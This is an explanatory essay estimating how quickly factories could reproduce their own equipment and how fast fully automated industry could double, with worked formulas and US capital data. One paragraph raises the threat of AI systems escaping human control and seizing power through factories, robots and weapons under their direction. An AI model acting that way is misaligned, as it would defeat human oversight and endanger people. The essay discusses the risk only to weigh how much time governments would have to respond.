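# How long existing factories take to produce their own equipment, and what that says about how fast robot-built industry could double

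## What it means for a factory to produce itself

The self-production time of a factory is the time it needs to make equipment equal to its own, measured by value, mass or number. For example, a workshop that has forty machines, can make all of them itself, and produces twenty a year needs two years to make a second set. If robots and artificial intelligence (AI) did all the work, and owners reinvested all the output in more equipment, industry as a whole could grow roughly as fast as its equipment can make more equipment. Published estimates for present-day production methods mostly fall between one and two years per doubling, while national economies have recently taken about thirty years to double.

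The Sprout-Waldron Company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, was close to a self-making workshop. *First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System* (1980), a memorandum W. E. Bradley wrote for NASA, describes the company, which built farm and food-processing equipment and pulp grinders for paper mills. It had a machine shop, a foundry, a woodworking shop, an assembly floor and a toolroom that maintained its own lathes and presses. Bradley thought that the whole complex, except possibly the foundry, could duplicate itself if people ran it. By his test, a shop can copy itself if it can make every part of its machines, provided that someone supplies raw materials, energy and the labour of running the machines and assembling the parts. He still expected the shop to buy steel rods and plates, abrasives, a power source and, for the robot operators he hoped to add, computer chips.

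*Closure* is the degree to which a production system makes all of its own parts and materials. *Feasibility*, the engineering part of the NASA study, divides it into three questions: can the system make every kind of part, in sufficient quantity, and fast enough? Making a missing part usually requires another machine, which has parts of its own. If each part on the list of parts to be made requires, on average, more than one new part, the list never ends. If each requires half a new part on average, a list of 1,000 grows to 2,000 and stops. World industry as a whole plainly has closure, since it made all its own machines. The NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

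### One workshop, several answers

Suppose each machine in the forty-machine workshop costs $200,000 and the building costs $2 million. The workshop's *capital stock*, meaning the machines, vehicles, buildings and other durable things it uses in production, is then worth $10 million. Its *output* is twenty machines a year, worth $4 million. To make them, it buys $1.5 million of steel, electricity and bearings from other firms, which leaves $2.5 million of *value added*.

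The self-production time now depends on what one counts. By number of machines, it is two years. By value, it is two and a half years, because the workshop must also earn the price of a second building. Dividing the capital by value added gives four years, because other firms' equipment made the steel and bearings, and only $2.5 million of the yearly output is the workshop's own contribution. All three answers are valid, but a workshop that buys most of its parts can appear to copy itself very quickly even though its suppliers' equipment does much of the production.

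*Depreciation* is the share of the capital stock that wears out or goes out of use each year. If two of the forty machines fail every year, two of the twenty new ones only replace them. *Utilization* is the share of its possible running time or output that a plant achieves. A workshop open 40 hours a week uses 24% of the 168 hours available, so the same machines could in principle make about four times as much if people or robots ran them day and night.

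The *doubling time* is how long the whole stock of equipment takes to double. It differs from the self-production time because new machines can start work before the second set is complete, which shortens the doubling time, while wear, construction delays and sales to buyers who are not building more workshops lengthen it.

### The limit that robots would remove

Today a second workshop would stand idle without a second crew. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher whose interviews did much to spread the argument, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024) that each additional machine is worth less as factories multiply and the number of workers per factory falls. The human population grows by only about 1% a year, and investors can't make it grow faster. As a result, Damon Binder writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026),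 people consume about four-fifths of economic output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

If a robot could do a worker's job, the workshop could make its own workers too, and labour would grow along with everything else that industry makes. Binder notes that a humanoid robot uses roughly the same parts as a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, adds that a single robot will probably never build another on its own. Instead, a whole array of factories would copy itself, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

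On this argument, industry could keep doubling without new inventions once the automation exists. Economists usually hold that rich countries grow through new ideas, but this assumes that workers can't be manufactured. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the economic models and finds that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

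Most economists nonetheless expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder's longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), argues that such forecasts in effect predict that full automation will not happen, which is a claim more about technology than about economics. That seems right, but a self-production time describes only what industry could do after full automation, so it can't help predict whether or when full automation will happen.

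Production might grow a lot even if automation is only partial. Binder estimates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because those freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the remaining one. This assumes that they could all learn that task, and that an economy busy building machines would need no more of it per unit of output than today's economy does.

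A reader of the series raised a different objection, asking who would buy a car every other day. Another reader replied that governments or companies in an arms race could absorb any amount of output without ordinary customers. So the growth depends on what the machines' owners want. Binder expects competition to push them to reinvest most of what they make, which is plausible for rival states but less obvious for everyone else.

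A robot's payback time also gives much too fast an estimate of how quickly robot-built industry could double. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Shulman warned that this financial return and the physical rate of copying would diverge. The wage reflects how scarce workers are now, and it would fall once robots were plentiful. The robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that built it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. Doubling everything in one year would require a whole new factory for that year's robots, raising the capital cost per robot about tenfold. Shulman still arrived at a doubling time of less than a year, but only by assuming large savings from mass production and better technology, so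 his estimate doesn't apply to factories as they are now.

### What there is to measure

No existing factory copies itself, but some do part of the work, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes many of them. At the Japanese company Fanuc, robots assemble robots of the same kind from parts that people supply. Fanuc's first nearly unmanned robot plant, which opened in 1981, lost money and closed, and the company did not revive the idea until 1998. Yamazaki Mazak, which makes machine tools, uses its own automated lines to machine components for the tools in those lines. Neither firm makes its steel or chips from raw materials. Every published estimate of how long a factory takes to produce itself is therefore inferred from plants that do only part of that work.

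Money is the most convenient basis for that inference because accountants already price everything a factory owns and sells. Shulman cites TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, which in 2022 had revenue of about $70 billion and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. At that rate, its sales would match the value of its plant and equipment in about seventeen months. But TSMC sells chips, and a chip plant consists of buildings and lithography machines, which other companies make at their own rates. The comparison is valid only to the extent that a dollar of one product can substitute for a dollar of another. Prices also include wages and profits, which full automation would change.

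The *mass ratio* is the tonnes of equipment that a plant or an industry makes in a year for each tonne of equipment it uses. Because it doesn't depend on prices, it would still be valid however much wages changed, but it counts a tonne of concrete floor the same as a tonne of precision bearings.

Another approach is to estimate how long industries that make production equipment, such as machine tools or robots, take to make as many units as they use. This comes closest to observing a factory reproduce itself, but it covers only one industry at a time. A machine-tool industry that could replace its own tools in a few months would still have to wait for steelworks and power stations. Combining the industries requires *input-output tables*, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other.

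### From von Neumann to Binder

Both the economic and the engineering versions of the idea trace back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In the 1930s he modelled an economy that grows by feeding its products back into production. In the later form set out in the lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, one table lists how much of each good every process uses up, and another lists how much it yields. The problem is to find the mix of processes that makes the whole economy grow fastest. That steady rate, with all output reinvested, is the *maximum growth rate*, or von Neumann growth rate. Vienneau (2014), in *Even if workers could live on air*, pointed out that the related case of an economy with zero wages and no unassisted human labour can be read as describing robots producing robots.

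After the Second World War, von Neumann imagined a machine that could reproduce itself while adrift in a sea of spare parts. Following instructions on a tape, it would pick up parts, check them and join them together, then copy the tape into the finished duplicate. This leaves closure unsolved, because the machine does not have to make its own parts. A team at NASA's 1980 summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), tried to solve this problem for a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself from lunar soil. NASA's next leadership declined to fund the plan. The team based its growth figures on the assumption that the factory would produce its own mass in a year, not on measurements of a working plant.

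In a 2023 interview, Shulman applied the question to the existing economy instead of the Moon, asking how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce another such set. In a note for Forethought that they called rough and tentative, Davidson and Hadshar compared the value of American factories with the value of what those factories produce and estimated about one to two years. Binder then applied von Neumann's method to American input-output tables and found a doubling time of about a year.

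These results agree, but they are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar say they learned of the factory comparison from Binder and another researcher, Constantin Arnscheidt. Binder's series builds on Arnscheidt's earlier work, and in it Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Both calculations also use data from the same American statistical agency, so an error in how that agency values old machinery would affect both.

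### Why the speed matters

A small head start leads to a large gap in production when output doubles quickly. If a country's industry doubles every year and a rival starts the same process two years later, the first country has four times the rival's production, as Binder points out. With a doubling time of five years, the same head start gives it about a third more production. With a doubling time of thirty years, the pace of recent decades, it gives 5% more. Military strength depends heavily on how much a country can build, and an automated arms industry would need hardly any workers.

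A head start alone does not let a country keep widening its lead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), also by Davidson, points out that two economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. For the gap to widen, growth must speed up as an economy gets larger, which Davidson thinks likely after full automation. Even then, the leader would need more than half of world output, or the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Closure matters for countries too, since none can now make advanced chips alone without a heavy short-term loss. Davidson is also fairly convinced by the objection that laggards can copy technology the leader had to invent, and that stopping them would take a large, deliberate effort.

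The other worry is that AI systems could escape human control. Many of the ways such a system might seize power involve new factories, robots and weapons under its direction, so a shorter doubling time would, other things equal, bring that danger sooner. Shulman is concerned about how much time people would have to respond. Treaties and systems for tracking where AI chips are take years to negotiate and build. Governments could start on them after the change became obvious if the shift to an automated economy took twenty years, but would need them in place beforehand if it took two.

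## Turning a self-production time into a doubling time

The workshop that has forty machines and builds twenty a year has a self-production time, T, of two years, counting only machines. Its stock could double in as little as 1.4 years or take more than five, depending on wear, reinvestment and construction delays. I assume throughout that steel, floor space and workers or robots are always available.

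### When new machines start work

Suppose the workshop puts each machine to work as soon as it is finished. Forty machines take 18 days to build the first new one. Forty-one machines build the next slightly faster, and by the end seventy-nine machines take nine days to build the eightieth. The forty intervals add up to 1.4 years.

The general formula treats this as a smooth flow. A stock of equipment K produces K/T a year, and if all of it joins the stock, K grows at the rate

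g = 1/T

which is 0.5 a year for the workshop. After t years the stock is e^(t/T) times its original size, where e is about 2.718. That reaches two when t/T equals the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, so the doubling time is 0.69T. A continuous rate of 0.5 means that the stock grows by 65% in a year, not 50%, because machines finished in January help to build those finished in December.

At the other extreme, the workshop could store its new machines until it had a complete second set. It would have forty machines for two years, eighty for the next two, and 160 after that. The doubling time would equal T, which is two years.

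An isolated plant that is useless until complete behaves like this, but an industry with many plants usually doesn't. A hundred such workshops that pooled their output could finish a new workshop about every week, and each would start work before the others were finished. So 0.69T is the better starting point for a whole industry, with any construction delay added separately.

### Wear and consumption

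If owners put only a share s of output into equipment, and a share d of the stock wears out each year, then

g = s/T − d

With everything reinvested and 10% depreciation, the workshop grows at 0.4 a year and doubles in 1.7 years. With half reinvested and no wear, it grows at 0.25 a year and doubles in 2.8 years. With half reinvested and 10% depreciation, it grows at 0.15 a year and doubles in 4.6 years, because replacing worn equipment takes the same amount out of half as much investment. Growth stops when the reinvested share (s) equals the depreciation rate (d) times the self-production time (T). For this workshop that share is 20%, roughly what rich economies invest of their output today.

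Ten per cent a year is a plausible depreciation rate for a mix of machines and buildings. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, American equipment typically depreciates by 10–20% a year and structures by 2–4%. But much of that is obsolescence, the value lost when something better comes along, which would not happen if technology stood still.

The formula also assumes that the same share of machines fails each year, whatever their age. If every machine instead ran perfectly for ten years and then broke, the workshop would grow at almost 0.5 a year and still double in 1.4 years, because hardly any machines in a stock growing this fast are ten years old.

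The reinvestment share can mean a share of output before or after replacement. In the formula above, s is a share of output before replacement, so it covers replacement as well as growth. Binder instead applies the share to what remains after replacement. In one example, a country that could grow at 0.8 a year grows half as fast if it saves half. By that definition, the workshop with 10% depreciation would grow at 0.2 a year and double in 3.5 years instead of 4.6. This is also why Binder finds that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, only about twice the time it would need if it reinvested everything.

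*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much people would choose to reinvest using the Ramsey rule, a standard rule from the economics of saving in which a single planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The planner's best growth rate is (r − ρ)/η, where r is the growth rate with everything reinvested, ρ is how heavily the planner discounts the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Estimates of η mostly fall between 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists found an average of 1.35. If ρ is close to zero, the workshop with 10% depreciation would double in 2.3 years at the survey average and in 3.5 years at η = 2. A serious risk of catastrophe would raise ρ and slow growth further, because the planner has less reason to save for a future that may not come.

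### Construction lags

A construction lag L is the time between committing materials to new capital and that capital starting to produce. The equipment that starts work today comes from output produced L years ago, when the stock was smaller. In steady growth it was smaller by the factor e^(−gL), so with full reinvestment and no wear

g = (1/T)e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides because the faster the workshop grows, the more growth it loses to the same wait. We can solve the equation by trial. For a six-month lag, putting the workshop's growth rate without a lag, 0.5, into the right-hand side gives 0.389. Putting that back in gives 0.412, then 0.407, and the answer settles at 0.408, a doubling time of 1.7 years. With a two-year lag, the guesses swing more widely before they settle at 0.284, and averaging each guess with its result takes fewer steps. The doubling time is then 2.4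 years. The two-year lag adds only about one year to the original 1.4 because projects begun earlier are finishing all the time.

This calculation assumes that growth settles to a steady rate. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, proved that an economy whose output is proportional to its capital has exactly one steady growth path when building takes time, and that it approaches that path in waves. A burst of construction adds a burst of new capacity once the building time has passed, which allows another burst of construction. A year or two of unusually fast or slow growth would therefore be poor evidence of the long-run rate.

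Lags matter most when factories are very productive. The table gives the doubling time in years for the workshop and for two faster versions of it.

| Self-production time | No lag | Six-month lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.39 | 1.70 | 2.44 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.63 |
| 0.2 years | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

Without a lag, a tenfold cut in T makes growth ten times faster. With a two-year lag, it makes growth only about three times faster. Rearranging the lag equation shows why:

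g = (1/L) × ln(1/(gT))

T now appears only inside a logarithm. What a factory makes can't add to production until L years later, however productive the factory is. Doubling its productivity doubles the number of copies under construction, which adds at most one extra doubling per lag period. Once T is below about 37% of L, shortening the lag by 1% raises growth more than shortening T by 1%.

In practice, builders commit materials throughout construction. If a factory takes two years to build and spending is spread evenly, the average piece of steel sits unused for only one year, so the effective lag is about half the construction time. The workshop would then double in about 2.0 years instead of 2.4.

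*Generically Distributed Investments on Flexible Projects and Endogenous Growth* (Bambi, Di Girolami and colleagues, 2016) compares economies that differ only in when they spend money on two-year projects. After a century, the economy that spent late was 9% ahead of one that spent evenly and 37% ahead of one that spent everything at the start. The earlier estimates reviewed in the paper differ on which pattern is realistic. One put 70% of the spending in the first half of year-long projects, while others found that almost nothing was spent until planning was over.

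Projects also differ in length. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) modelled a delay in which some investment starts producing almost at once and some much later. When the average delay equals T/s, growth falls to 62% of what it would be without any delay. For the workshop with full reinvestment, the average delay is then two years and the doubling time is 2.2 years, compared with 2.4 if every project takes exactly two years. The doubling time is shorter when project lengths vary because the output of early projects can be reinvested sooner, which more than makes up for the late ones.

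Such a model overestimates growth when growth is very fast, because its result depends increasingly on the few projects that finish almost immediately. With an average delay of two years, a workshop made ten times as productive would grow 4.4 times as fast under this model, but 3.1 times as fast under a fixed lag. Real factories have some minimum construction time, so the fixed lag is the safer assumption when growth is very fast.

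Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that they could ignore delays because their estimates of productivity and saving were more uncertain. That may be reasonable for judging whether growth could rise about tenfold, but it is less reasonable for estimating a doubling time, which the same delay lengthens from 1.4 years to 2.2.

All the corrections fit into one equation:

g = (s/T)e^(−gL) − d

With a six-month lag and 10% depreciation, the workshop doubles in 2.1 years if it reinvests all its output and in 5.2 years if it reinvests half. The reinvested output includes replacements for worn-out equipment.

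### Common errors

It is easy to mistake T for the doubling time. Forethought's note does this when it gives a doubling time of two years for a $1 billion factory that produces $0.5 billion of value a year. If new output starts producing as soon as it is made, the doubling time is 1.4 years. The note's worked example uses the correct ratio for T, capital divided by yearly value, but its summary table inverts it, which gives a growth rate instead of a time.

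Treating T as the doubling time understates growth, while ignoring wear and lags overstates it. In this example the two errors nearly cancel, because with 10% depreciation and a six-month lag the doubling time is 2.1 years, close to T. They would not cancel for a much faster factory. If T were 0.2 years, the same wear and lag would give a doubling time of 0.37 years, almost twice T.

Ignoring replacement causes the largest error in the doubling time when little output is reinvested. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that if a human-equivalent AI cost about $15,000 to build, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could grow by 30% a year. Their full formula subtracts depreciation, but they left it out of this calculation because they assumed it was far below 30%. An average depreciation rate of 10% would cut growth to 20% and lengthen the doubling time from 2.3 years to 3.5. Since much of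 the capital in their model is computer hardware, which goes out of date quickly, 10% may well be too low.

It is also possible to count a lag twice. Investors who wait two years for a factory must finance it in the meantime, and the measured value of capital includes that cost. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a 5% cost of capital, at which a two-year wait adds about 10%. A T based on such values is already slightly too long before anyone applies the lag equation. The remedy is to charge only for the part of the growth rate above the interest rate i:

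g = (1/T)e^(−(g − i)L)

For the workshop with a two-year lag, this correction shortens the doubling time from 2.4 years to 2.3. Binder leaves it out of the economy-wide calculation because growth there is much faster than the interest rate. It would matter more in a slow-growing economy. If growth were no faster than the interest rate, the measured values would already include the whole cost of waiting. A T based on tonnes or numbers of machines contains no finance costs, so it needs the full lag correction.

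## Estimating from money: capital divided by yearly output

Every doubling time in the previous section depends on T, the self-production time. The quickest way to estimate T is to divide the value of an industry's capital stock by its yearly value added, which gives its *capital-output ratio* in years. Forethought's note does this for American manufacturing in 2022, which had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and $2.6 trillion of value added, so T is 2.1 years. With full reinvestment and no wear or construction delays, the stock would double in 1.4 years.

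The note mistakenly prints both amounts in billions, but the error cancels out in the ratio. Its data come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a commercial reprint of the BEA's tables, lists manufacturers' capital in 2022 as $5,464 billion.

NIST (2024), the yearly report on manufacturing by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides that capital into 35% structures, 32% equipment and 33% intellectual property, which is mostly research and software. Copies of today's factories could reuse the existing designs for free. Without intellectual property, the capital falls to $3.6 trillion and T to 1.4 years. Binder also counts only equipment and structures. Leaving out intellectual property makes T slightly too short, because value added still includes the research that manufacturers do for themselves.

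Newer data barely change the ratio. Thomas, in *U.S. Production*, puts manufacturing value added at $2.9 trillion in 2025. Manufacturers' capital was $5.7 trillion in 2023. All private non-residential capital grew by 3.2% the following year, according to *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. If manufacturing capital grew at the same rate, it was about $5.9 trillion at the start of 2025. Dividing that by value added gives a T of 2.0 years, or still about 1.4 years without intellectual property.

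Individual industries are harder to measure because NIST gives their value added in 2017 prices, while the capital figures are in 2023 prices. For all manufacturing, value added in 2025 was $2.4 trillion in 2017 prices and $2.9 trillion in current prices, a difference of about a fifth. The last column of the table adjusts every industry for that same difference.

| Industry | Capital, 2023 ($ billion) | Value added, 2023 ($ billion, 2017 prices) | Uncorrected ratio (years) | Corrected ratio (years) |
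|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles and parts | 375 | 223 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Machinery | 341 | 152 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Fabricated metals | 288 | 122 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Computers and electronics | 721 | 299 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Primary metals | 256 | 93 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Chemicals | 1,581 | 424 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| All manufacturing | 5,679 | 2,300 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The correction is crude. For example, if electronics prices rose less than average, the industry's true ratio is closer to 2.4 years. Machinery's value added also fell by about 7% between 2023 and 2025, which would raise its ratio a little. Value added in vehicles and electronics hardly changed.

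All these ratios count intellectual property as capital. The chemical industry, which includes medicines, owns more of it than any other industry and raises the average ratio for manufacturing. NIST's figures imply that intellectual property makes up about 35% of the capital of the group that contains machinery, vehicles and electronics. If the share is the same in each of these three industries, their ratios without intellectual property are about 1.2 years for machinery, 0.9 for vehicles and 1.3 for electronics.

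### Why value added is the right divisor

Dividing the forty-machine workshop's $10 million of capital by its $4 million of yearly sales leaves out the equipment of the firms that supplied its $1.5 million of steel, electricity and bearings. An economy copying itself would have to copy that equipment too.

Suppose the suppliers, all the way back to the mine and the power station, use $3 million of equipment to make that $1.5 million of goods. Then $13 million of equipment produces $4 million of machines a year, and T is 3.25 years. The ratio of capital to value added is four years for the workshop and two years for its suppliers. T is the average of these two ratios, weighted by how much of the $4 million each contributes.

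The same reasoning applies to any machine. Its price consists of the value its maker added plus the price of the parts and materials. The price of the parts consists of the value that *their* makers added plus what those makers bought, and so on back to the ore. The price of a machine is therefore the sum of the value added along its supply chain. If stage 1 contributes a share w₁ of the price and has a capital-output ratio k₁, and so on for the other stages, then

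T = w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + w₃k₃ + …

Gross output, the total of all firms' sales, can't replace value added here because it counts suppliers' work more than once. Steel is counted when the mill sells it, again as part of a door panel, and again as part of a car. Dividing American manufacturing's capital by its 2022 gross output of $6.9 trillion would give a T of less than ten months, or about six months excluding intellectual property from the capital. Shulman's comparison of TSMC's revenue with its plant has the same fault, since part of the revenue pays for suppliers' work.

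Manufacturing's two-year ratio is only part of the average that the formula requires. NIST estimates that industries outside manufacturing contributed 45% of the value added behind American manufactured goods in 2022. Mining contributed 8% and used about $2.0 trillion of capital that year. Even if mining sold only to manufacturers and their suppliers, its ratio would be 5.6 years, and it would add less than half a year to the average. Professional and business services contributed another 8%, and much of that work needs little more than an office. The full average could therefore be higher or lower than manufacturing's own ratio, and finding the right weights for equipment requires input-output tables.

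Mines are one of the stages, so the average includes the cost of raw materials at today's prices. It does not account for ores getting poorer as demand grows.

It also leaves out roads, water systems and publicly owned power stations, which manufacturers use but do not own. Binder counts about $7 trillion of these on top of $27 trillion of private equipment and structures, an increase of about a quarter. The same increase would lengthen manufacturing's T, excluding intellectual property, from 1.4 years to 1.8.

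### Replacement cost, book value and age

The BEA values a machine at what it would cost to replace today, minus an allowance for its age. Company accounts usually start from what the firm originally paid, which inflation makes too low. American administrative and support firms had $318 billion of capital in 2023 at replacement cost, but $245 billion in CEIC's companion table at historical cost. Calculating T from the second figure would make it 23% too short. The gap is probably larger for factories, whose buildings may be decades old.

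The BEA's figures are *net*, meaning they include an allowance for age, so they understate what a second set of equipment would cost. A ten-year-old lathe might sell for a third of the price of a new one and still cut metal just as fast, but anyone copying the workshop would have to make a new lathe at full cost. T should therefore be calculated from *gross* replacement cost, which values everything as if it were new.

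A US Census Bureau survey of manufacturers, which NIST reproduces, gives a rough idea of the difference. In 2017, manufacturers owned buildings and machinery that had originally cost $3.4 trillion, before depreciation. Their value added that year was about $2.1 trillion, so T was 1.6 years. This is probably still too short, because many of the assets were bought long ago at lower prices. If the average asset was ten years old and prices had risen by 2% a year, buying everything new would have cost 22% more, and T would have been 2.0 years.

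So Forethought's estimate of two years is about right, partly by luck. Its note includes intellectual property, which makes T too long, and uses net values, which make T too short, and these errors roughly cancel. The Census figure also doesn't depend on how the BEA estimates the value of old machinery, because it comes from what manufacturers reported paying.

The depreciation rate has to match the measure of capital. Net values fall every year as machines age, so the 10% used for the workshop is reasonable for them. Gross values fall only when a firm retires an asset. In 2017, manufacturers retired 1.8% of their assets at original cost, a share that would be somewhat higher in current prices. A T of 2.0 years with 1.8% depreciation gives a doubling time of 1.4 years. Using 10% instead would count ageing twice and lengthen the doubling time to 1.7 years.

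### Do wages have to come out first?

According to FRED's *Wages and salaries*, American manufacturers paid their workers $1.02 trillion in 2022, about 39% of value added. Workers spend most of that on food, rent and other living expenses. If only the remaining $1.6 trillion of value added could go into new equipment, T would be about 3.5 years. Forethought acknowledges that labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, so ignoring it makes the estimate a bit too fast, but expects the ability of automated factories to run day and night to more than make up for this.

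But T depends only on how much output there is, and wages affect who receives it. A lathe makes the same number of shafts whether or not its operator is paid. What workers consume already lowers the reinvestment share, s, in the previous section's formulas, so subtracting their wages from output would count the same loss twice. If robots did the work, the owners could reinvest the output that workers now consume.

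Free labour would also make goods that take a lot of labour cheaper relative to the rest. If an industry's output contained machines and buildings in the same proportions as its capital stock, price changes would alter both sides of the ratio by the same proportion, and T would stay the same. Manufacturing only partly meets this condition, because about half of its physical capital is buildings, which construction firms put up. A large change in building costs would therefore shift the ratio.

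The cost of the robots does have to be added, because the economy must copy them too. At Binder's figure of $70,000 for a year of full-time work, 2022 wages would pay for about 15 million full-time workers. Replacing each with a $30,000 robot would cost about $440 billion and lengthen T from 2.1 years to 2.3. At $100,000 per robot, it would cost $1.5 trillion and T would be 2.7 years. If the factories ran around the clock, one robot could do the work of about four people, and the extra cost per unit of output would be a quarter as large.

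The robots would also need computers to control them. Binder allows five cents of data-centre capital for each dollar of yearly wages, which comes to about $50 billion here. In Binder's economy-wide model, including both robots and computers lowers the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56 a year.

Forethought concludes that robots could initially double in roughly a year or less, rather than two years, because it expects management by superhuman AI to make factories two to four times as productive. That may happen, but no data from existing factories support a gain of that size, so the two-year ratio better describes present-day production.

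### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

Davidson and Hadshar's second method starts from wages instead of capital. They imagine that robots as capable as people appear tomorrow and have to make more robots without human help. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good AI direction, might be twice as productive as the average worker, so it would earn $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

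Binder's robot pays for itself in six weeks, almost entirely because Binder assumes a price of $30,000. Its yearly earnings, about $260,000, are close to what Davidson and Hadshar's wage figures imply. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that humanoid robots now cost $30,000 to $150,000 to produce, which on their wage figures gives a payback time of six weeks to seven and a half months. Binder uses the result only to show that robots are cheap compared with the labour they replace, not as a doubling time.

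Davidson and Hadshar correct for the problem, raised by Shulman, that a robot's price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If the owner now spreads that cost over ten years of robots, a doubling time of one year makes the factory cost per robot ten times as high, and a doubling time of two years makes it five times as high.

An equation makes the adjustment easier to follow. Let P be the robot's price, V its yearly earnings, c the share of the price that pays for the factory, and W the number of years over which the owner now writes the factory off. A robot can pay for another robot and its share of a new factory after T years, where

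VT = (1 − c)P + cPW/T

If c is zero, T is five months. With a ten-year write-off and c equal to a fifth, T is 1.1 years. If the whole price goes to the factory, T is 2.0 years. Davidson and Hadshar describe this last case, in which a robot earns about five times as much in two years as in five months (they write six in their note), just enough to cover a fivefold cost.

They also note that doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks rather than the year or two it takes now, which would be very expensive. Both problems largely disappear with a doubling time of around two years, so they settle on one to two years. They then suggest that cheap AI could halve the cost of robots by replacing engineers and managers, which would shorten the doubling time to about a year or less. They put less weight on this method than on the first.

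In steady growth at rate g, the same equation holds with 1/g in place of T, so the result is a self-production time, and the doubling time is 0.69 times as long. A self-production time of one to two years therefore means a doubling time of 0.7 to 1.4 years. Cutting a robot's price shortens T less than it shortens the payback time. If the factory makes up most of the cost, T varies with the square root of the price, so a robot at a quarter of the price only halves T. Binder's six-week robot would have a T of six months if the factory accounts for a fifth of its price, and thirteen months if the factory accounts for all of it.

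Even the corrected method leaves out the equipment that robots would work with. A machinist earns $40,000 because there is a lathe to run, and adding a second robot without a second lathe would earn nothing. For every $70,000 of yearly wages (Binder's figure for one full-time worker), American manufacturing has about $250,000 of buildings and equipment and produces about $178,000 of value added a year. At present working hours, a $100,000 robot and its workplace would therefore take 2.0 years to produce value added equal to their combined value, and a $30,000 robot and its workplace would take 1.6.

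But this is the first method again, with the same capital and value added expressed per worker. Once the second method includes all the equipment that has to be copied, it is no longer separate evidence for an estimate of one to two years.

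## Estimating from mass: tonnes made per tonne of equipment

Full automation would change many of the prices behind the money-based estimates, but not the weight of a given machine. By weight, T is one divided by the mass ratio, which is the tonnes of equipment made per year for each tonne in use. If each machine in the forty-machine workshop weighs four tonnes, the workshop uses 160 tonnes of machines to make 80 tonnes a year. Its mass ratio is 0.5 and T is two years, the same as when counting machines.

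But heavy, simple things can dominate the result. If the workshop's building weighs 1,000 tonnes, including it raises T to 14.5 years, although the building is mostly concrete and makes up only a fifth of the workshop's value. Weight can also make T look too short. A second factory needs counterweights, spindles (the shafts that hold a machine tool's cutter) and chips, but a foundry that pours counterweights makes far more tonnes per tonne of equipment than a plant that grinds spindles, and a chip plant makes hardly any.

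Suppliers' equipment counts here as it does in money, but the stages add up instead of averaging out. Each tonne of a finished machine has passed through a mine, a steelworks, a foundry and a workshop, and each of them needs equipment to handle it. If the first stage uses m₁ tonnes of equipment for every tonne of finished machines a year, the second uses m₂, and so on, then

T = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

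Scrap makes the early stages larger. If a fifth of the metal ends up as shavings, the foundry must pour 1.25 tonnes for each finished tonne. The mass ratio of a single plant gives only one term of this sum, so T for the whole chain is always longer than the time for that plant alone.

### A machine shop that one machinist could copy

Carl Feynman's *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) estimates how long a machine shop weighing 6,250 kg would take to duplicate itself. Feynman, an engineer who has worked on robots and supercomputers, started from the weight and price of the shop's machines, subtracted the cost of the steel, and treated the rest as labour. He estimated that one machinist would need about a year, so the shop would make roughly its own weight in equipment per year, a mass ratio of one. A professional machinist agreed with the figure, though Feynman calls this weak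 evidence.

This estimate still depends on prices. At Binder's $70,000 a year, that labour implies the machines cost about $11 per kilogram plus the steel. That is less per kilogram than a new car, and seems low for precision machines. If the machines cost three times as much, the same method would give about three years. Feynman notes that his method overstates labour, because a machine's price also covers transport, marketing and profit. But machine-tool makers may save labour with specialised equipment that the shop lacks. He tried to allow for this by including devices for winding motors, rolling sheet metal and grinding ball bearings, but accepts that he may have missed some.

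Feynman then replaced the machinist with a robot and made three adjustments:

- He shrank everything to a fifth of its normal length, width and height. A cutter moving at its usual speed then has a fifth as far to travel, so each job takes a fifth of the time. Stiffness and relative accuracy stay the same, although electric motors and ovens do not shrink as well.
- He ran the shop day and night, which makes it four times as fast.
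- He doubled the time because the robot would be clumsier than a person.

Together these cut the time from a year to about five weeks, a tenth as long. He calls the result an Autofac. It weighs 50 kg, fits in a cubic metre and has a mass ratio of ten.

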